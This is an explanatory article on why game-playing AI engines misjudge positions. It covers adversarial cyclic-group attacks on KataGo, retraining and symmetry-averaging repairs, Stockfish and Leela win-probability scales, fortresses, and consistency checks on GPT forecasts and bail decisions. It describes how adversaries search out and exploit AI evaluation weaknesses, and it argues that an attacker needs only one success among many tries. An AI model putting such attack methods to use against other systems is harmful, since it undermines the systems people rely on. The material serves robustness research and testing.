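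These results show that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Convolution could still make it worse, and a much deeper transformer could avoid it. Wu's suggestion that networks count a ring's liberties more than once also remains possible, since a transformer could learn to pass information from stone to stone too. Too little depth seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

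Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions where its method of judging groups fails. But Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), found a similar weakness in networks trained on a million human games instead. Their convolutional network had a mean squared error of 2.58 on circular patterns, where the maximum is 4. Circular patterns are rare in human games and in self-play, so a shortage of examples could explain both results.

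Ju and colleagues also tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Its error on the circular patterns was 1.07, and what they call the attack probability fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a large improvement, but if every position is a win or a loss, the network's error is still slightly higher than the 1 it would get by scoring every position as even. The test also used 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, so it measures resistance to the old attack and not to one trained against the new network.

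### How far the repairs worked

Retraining made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of games against the 2022 network even at ten million visits. Against the retrained networks, the best adversaries won 56% and 42% at 65,536 visits, and the two separate adversaries almost never won at 4,096. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network set up nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer attacks still worked.

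Repairing a known weakness also took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This doesn't put the defender ahead, because a developer has to find a weakness, or wait for someone else to find it, before repairing it, while an attacker needs only one attack that works.

The evidence that the repairs failed to generalise is stronger. After more than a year of retraining on rings, the May 2024 network still lost to a larger ring. After nine rounds against different rings, the final version lost to another variation. A person would see these as the same trick, and an amateur can defend against it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. A human expert also carried out several of the new attacks by hand.

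More search helped a retrained KataGo against adversaries less than it should have. Tseng and colleagues compared how much search it needed to beat an adversary with how much it needed to beat a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search. It needed more to beat the strongest adversaries, although they are much weaker players than the copy.

Wu, in his comment on *Beyond the Board*, gives a plausible reason why training on one ring doesn't protect against the next. Rings differ in size, how solidly their stones connect, whether they enclose an eye (an empty space that an opponent cannot easily fill), how many liberties each group has, and whether a ko is involved. Ten features with three possibilities each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play explores them well, and the network doesn't apply enough of what it learns from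 them to rings.

An adversary's low win rate is weak evidence that the value function is sound, so a tester should also keep some misjudged positions out of training and check the retrained network's estimates on them directly.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a more efficient way to produce them. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

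### Repairs aimed at the estimate itself

A developer can also change how a program produces its estimate, without collecting misjudged positions. In Go, the program can evaluate all eight orientations of a board and average the results:

v̄(s) = (v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(s₈)) / 8.

Rotating or reflecting the board only reorders the terms in the average, so the average passes every symmetry check exactly. Computing it takes eight network evaluations instead of one.

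The average can still be wrong. In the earlier example, seven orientations give 80% and one gives 11%, so the average is 71%. If 80% is correct, averaging reduces the largest error from 69 percentage points to 9. If 11% is correct, the average is still off by 60 points, and averaging has hidden the disagreement that could have exposed the error. A tester should therefore check the individual outputs for consistency before averaging them.

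Wang and colleagues describe averaging the policy over the board's symmetries as KataGo's default behaviour, but their cyclic attack still worked. Averaging cannot remove an error that the network makes in every orientation. Tseng and colleagues list only one orientation at the start of KataGo's search in the settings for their later training runs, so their results are little evidence of whether averaging all eight would have made the attacks harder. In chess, the method would apply only to the few positions without pawns or castling rights.

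Grupen instead changed AlphaZero's training to bring its policy and value function into closer agreement. One change, value-informed selection, gives the value function more influence over which moves the program plays in training, so that it explores more kinds of position. Another, value-informed symmetric augmentation, adds rotated and reflected positions to the training data and accounts for how uncertain the value estimates are.

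Grupen reports that these changes made AlphaZero more robust. They could help with errors in positions that the policy normally avoids, but the two outputs can also agree on a wrong answer, as KataGo's did in the gift attack. The solved games used to measure value errors, such as Connect Four, are also played on much smaller boards than those on which the attacks work. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won with their characteristic tricks only on boards of at least 11 by 11.

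### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu still regards the problem as unsolved. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, he says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But it can still misevaluate a large enough ring with an unusual combination of features, and nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such rings. He gives no error rate, so it's unclear how rare these failures have become.

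His work on 9-by-9 boards shows that retraining also leaves gaps in ordinary positions. KataGo's evaluations of 9-by-9 openings were too unreliable for the opening book he wanted to build, so he spent several months training a special network on a wide variety of positions, including many that KataGo had evaluated wrongly. The new network was much better, but many side variations still had questionable estimates, such as a win rate of 70% where the true value must be a win, a draw or a loss. In a larger version of the book released in 2026, most main lines kept their evaluations from the 2024 version, but some variations changed a great deal, according to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026).

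KataGo's main networks have changed considerably since the last published attacks. In May 2024, the project began releasing stronger networks with a larger convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because their modified software could not yet run them. In its May 2026 release notes, the project announced experimental support for training transformers. By August, it had released a transformer network, and the Go analysis website AI Sensei had switched to it. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports much stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

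Tseng and colleagues found transformers slower to train and weaker than convolutional networks for the same amount of computation. That finding no longer holds for KataGo's best networks, but their evidence that a transformer can misjudge rings is still valid. AI Sensei didn't mention cyclic positions in its announcement, and nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on the new transformer or on the larger convolutional networks before it.

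## Using an engine's estimate in analysis

A player reviewing a game with an engine usually sees a single number beside the board. Whether to trust that number depends partly on what it stands for, which differs between Stockfish, Leela and KataGo, and partly on how the position was chosen.

### What current programs report

On Stockfish's scale, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning. The developers set this scale by fitting a curve to the results of games that the program plays against itself. In the version described in Stockfish's *WDL model* (win, draw, loss), +1.00 meant a 50% chance of winning at move 32 of a game played at one of the project's standard time limits. The current model uses the amount of material on the board instead of the move number. The developers refitted it using about two million games on 1 September 2026, four days before the release commit for Stockfish 19.

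Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces the log entry with the new parameters. They describe a board with 58 points of material, where a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and a game starts with 78. For a score of x pawns, they imply

chance of winning ≈ 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x) / 0.199)).

Replacing x with −x gives the chance of losing, and draws make up the rest.

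Websites may convert the same score differently. A forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the formula from Lichess's page on accuracy. With x in pawns, it is

win % = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.368x)) − 1).

The table compares the two. The expected score counts a draw as half a win.

| Stockfish score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score | Lichess formula |
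|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.05% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | <0.01% | 75% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | <0.01% | 96% | 63% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | <0.01% | 99.7% | 68% |

Stockfish's curve is so steep that a probable draw at +0.50 becomes a probable win at +1.50. The Lichess curve is much flatter, which is more realistic for games between people, who often lose an advantage. Stockfish's documentation likewise says that the chances depend on the opponent and the time limit.

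The September change also shows why a quoted score needs a version number. The developers estimated that a score of 0.78 in the builds just before the change corresponds to 1.00 after it. The change affects only the displayed scores, not the engine's moves.

The score also does not count material. Tang and colleagues removed pieces from positions in grandmaster games and measured how far Stockfish 17's score moved. Removing a white queen lowered the score by about 8 pawns on average, and removing a white pawn lowered it by about 1.6, so by this measure a queen is worth about five pawns instead of the traditional nine or ten. They suggest this is because the score is linked to winning chances, and further losses matter less once a player is already losing.

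Scores close to 200 are a special case. Since version 16, Stockfish reports 200.00 for a position that an endgame tablebase lists as won, and subtracts 0.01 for each half-move needed to reach it. A score of 199.50 means that Stockfish has found a forced route to such a position in 25 moves.

Leela's networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). Before that, they gave only an expected score. Users should display all three numbers if they can, because the score alone doesn't show how likely a draw is.

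KataGo reports a win rate and a score lead, its estimate of how many points a player is ahead. Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.1*, which documents a software library for reading KataGo's output, also lists a standard deviation for the score, a separate self-play score and the number of visits each move received. The win rate and the score lead are worth reading together. A win rate of 30% with a lead close to zero may come from miscounting a single point, as in the endgame puzzles that KataGo got wrong. If a player with a reported lead of 100 points turns out to be losing, KataGo has misjudged whether a large group will live.

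### Ordinary and adversarial use

A player who checks finished games will rarely meet a severe error. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found gaps above 0.5 in q for 0.03% of positions when they played Leela's recommended move after a search of 400 visits. If that rate applied equally to every position, a game with 80 analysed positions would contain

80 × 0.0003 = 0.024

such cases on average, or about one in every 42 games. Smaller gaps are more common. At the measured rate of 0.2%, a gap above 0.25 would turn up about once in six games.

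The figure of one in 42 is only a rough guide. The published 0.03% is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from one in 36 to one in 50. The tests covered only middle-game positions, and the check looks for contradictions, so it misses errors that persist after the recommended move. Severe errors also tend to come in runs, so fewer games contain one than the average suggests. If Leela's evaluation is wrong for 20 moves in a row, for example, all 20 errors fall in one game.

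An attacker needs only one success among a large number of attempts. If a share r of positions fails and the attacker tries n of them independently, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.0003, the chance of at least one serious error is 2.4% among 80 positions, 95% among 10,000 and practically 100% among 100,000, although the program is equally reliable in all three cases. Lan and colleagues could choose from about 600,000 altered boards per Go game, and their search found a serious error by KataGo's network in nearly every game.

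That result came from a different game and from a network without look-ahead, and look-ahead made such errors much harder to find. It doesn't mean that KataGo misjudges a typical position in nearly every game. The low rate in ordinary chess games also doesn't mean that an attacker will fail.

The low rate applies to positions taken as they come, as when a player reviews a recent game or a researcher averages over thousands of games, but not to a puzzle chosen for posting online because engines get it wrong. Opening preparation can be adversarial too. Feng and colleagues note that grandmasters look for lines that exploit inaccuracies in computer evaluations, so an opponent may have spent weeks searching for a position where the engine's estimate is misleading.

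A user can also create this problem alone. At the same error rate, someone who examines 1,000 variations has about a 26% chance of including at least one severe error. Choosing the variation with the highest score then favours positions that the engine overrates.

### Fortresses

Some evaluation errors occur without an attacker. A fortress in chess is a position where one side has much less material but the other cannot break through, so the game is a draw. Engines often score fortresses as wins for the side with more material, because that side still has its extra material at the end of every line the search examines. A longer search only finds more positions with the same wrong score.

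*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes an engine tournament game in which Leela, using a network trained by Monroe and Chalmers, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish scored one position from the game at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A newer network by the same researchers, without look-ahead, gave the defending side a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss. It assigned a 92.8% probability to the only move that holds the draw.

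*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025), a chess column by Luke McShane, describes a similar case from April 2025. Stockfish rated a position as almost certainly won, and Leela then sacrificed its queen to build a fortress. Stockfish's queen and rooks could not break through, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

There is little evidence that Leela handles fortresses better than other engines. Monroe and Chalmers chose their example to show what their network could do, and both games became known because Leela saved them. An undated essay, *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, claims that Leela does no better on the fortresses it discusses. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes several fortresses in a set of positions that are difficult for engines, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one tournament.

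No well-known study has measured how often Stockfish 19 misjudges fortresses. Because it was trained on Leela's scores, it may evaluate positions somewhat as Leela does, but the games above don't show whether it does.

### Checking one number

A user who doubts an estimate can run five checks, roughly in order of effort.

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Play out the main line | A score that collapses, or a winning score that never leads to progress | Better moves outside the line; errors that last beyond its end |
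| 2. Compare an equivalent position | Estimates that depend on colour or orientation | Errors that are the same in both versions |
| 3. Raise the visits and watch for jumps | Moves that a short search neglected | Errors that continue down every line |
| 4. Ask an engine of a different design | Errors specific to one network or search method | Errors that both engines share |
| 5. Look the position up in a tablebase | Any wrong result in a position the tablebase covers | Everything with too many pieces |

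Monroe and Chalmers' fortress shows how the steps work on a difficult position.

A user can first check the estimate by playing out the line. A lead of seven pawns should soon bring further captures or a forced checkmate, but in the game Stockfish's score stayed high for more than 100 moves without a win. Playing out only ten moves would not have revealed the problem. A user should therefore look for progress as well as a steady score, and continue until one side breaks through or the 50-move rule approaches. Pawn moves and sacrifices restart that count, so an engine can keep scoring a fortress as winning for much longer than 50 moves.

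The second step would probably not help here. Exchanging the colours produces the same fortress with the other side defending, and a search that cannot detect one version is unlikely to detect the other. Nobody has published this test for the position. Colour exchange is generally a useful check on Stockfish but a weak one on Leela. A left-right reflection is a better test of Leela if neither player can castle. In Go, KataGo's analysis engine can evaluate all eight orientations of the board in parallel.

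Stockfish can give different estimates on repeated runs when it uses several processor threads, so a user comparing a position with its transformed version should set it to one thread and start each search afresh. Stockfish 19 reports an error and stops if its stricter validation rejects a position, but this validation does not detect castling rights lost in the transformation if the position is still legal.

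More visits didn't correct the fortress's score either. It was still +7 after eleven billion positions, and a user watching only for jumps could have taken that stability as confirmation. The third step works better when a short search has overlooked a move. Doubling the visits several times is more informative than one long search because the user can see when the score changes. Feng and colleagues also added up the differences from the shallow score over the whole search, which captures temporary swings that comparing only the first and last scores would miss.

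A jump in an engine's estimate deserves much more attention when it changes the expected result from a win to a draw than when the same side is still winning. In one of Hu and colleagues' positions, Stockfish put Black about 6.4 pawns ahead at a depth of 12 half-moves and found checkmate for Black in eight moves at depth 18, so the expected winner stayed the same. For a long analysis, Stockfish's documentation recommends displaying only the best line, because calculating several takes effort away from finding the best move.

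The fourth step exposes the error. Stockfish's +7 corresponds to a score of about −1 for the defender, while the percentages from the Leela-type network give 0.022 − 0.215 = −0.19. The engines disagree by about 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. This disagreement doesn't establish which engine is right, but it gives the user a specific question to examine, namely whether the stronger side can get in. If every entry square is covered and the defender always has a safe waiting move, a person can confirm the draw without calculating 100 moves.

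Another useful check is to change the feature that supposedly explains the estimate and see whether the estimate changes. Monroe and Chalmers did this with another position, in which Leela advanced a pawn to trap a white rook. Their network gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning. When they removed the white pawn that made the trap possible, the estimate fell to 17.1%, even though Black was now better off in material. This drop supports the explanation that the network had recognised the trap.

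Agreement between two engines is less informative than it looks, because they may share errors, as several Go programs do with cyclic (ring-shaped) groups. When a large ring is on the board, a second neural program is therefore a weak check, and counting the liberties by hand is better.

The final step is to check a tablebase, which would settle whether the fortress holds if few enough pieces remained. The positions people most want to check often have too many. In the April 2025 game, at least nine pieces and pawns remained after the queen sacrifice, and the largest tablebases in general use cover seven. Stockfish can still reach tablebase positions during its search if the user has installed the files. A score of +7 instead of one near 200 would then mean that it had found no forced route to a tablebase win. Exact solvers play this role in Go, but only for endgames that divide into separate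 areas.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong move

Engines can misjudge a fortress and still defend it correctly. The mathematician Roger Penrose composed a locked position in which Black has far more material but White can draw by moving back and forth. Datta writes in *CHESS#1244* that every engine scores the position as winning for Black, yet an engine playing White finds the right moves and draws.

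To choose a move, the engine only has to rank the moves correctly. If two moves hold the draw and a third loses, scores of −7.0, −7.1 and −9.5 are enough to avoid the losing move, even though the first two scores are badly wrong.

A wrong estimate of a fortress is more likely to hurt the attacking side, usually just before the fortress is complete. An engine that scores the fortress at +7 may choose it over a slower line that wins. People make the same mistake. McShane describes a 1970 game in which Black offered his queen for a knight to close the position. White took the queen at once and could only draw, although later analysis found that he could have won by delaying the capture.

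Checking an engine's estimate matters most when the estimate itself is the answer, for example when a commentator says who was winning or a researcher uses scores as data. It also matters for labels such as "blunder", which Stockfish doesn't produce but websites often derive from changes in its score. If the score is +7 in a fortress and drops to 0 after a harmless move, a website may call that move a blunder even though the position was a draw throughout.

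### The same checks on forecasts and legal judgements

Fluri and colleagues applied consistency checks to language models in 2023 as well, on questions where the right answer is unknown or disputed. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts and checked them against known relations: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, rewording a question must not change the answer, and a predicted sprint record must not get slower in later years. GPT-4 failed the opposite-event check by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but it failed a harder check of conditional probabilities 58.8% of the time. Instructing GPT-4 to consider the opposite event reduced its opposite-event failures from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so training a model to pass one check may not make it more consistent in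 general. In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A separate model for predicting human rights violations rarely changed its decision when the researchers reworded a random fact, but it changed half of its "no violation" decisions when they reworded the fact it relied on most. Fluri and colleagues warn that these checks can only find errors, so a future model that passes them all could still be wrong.
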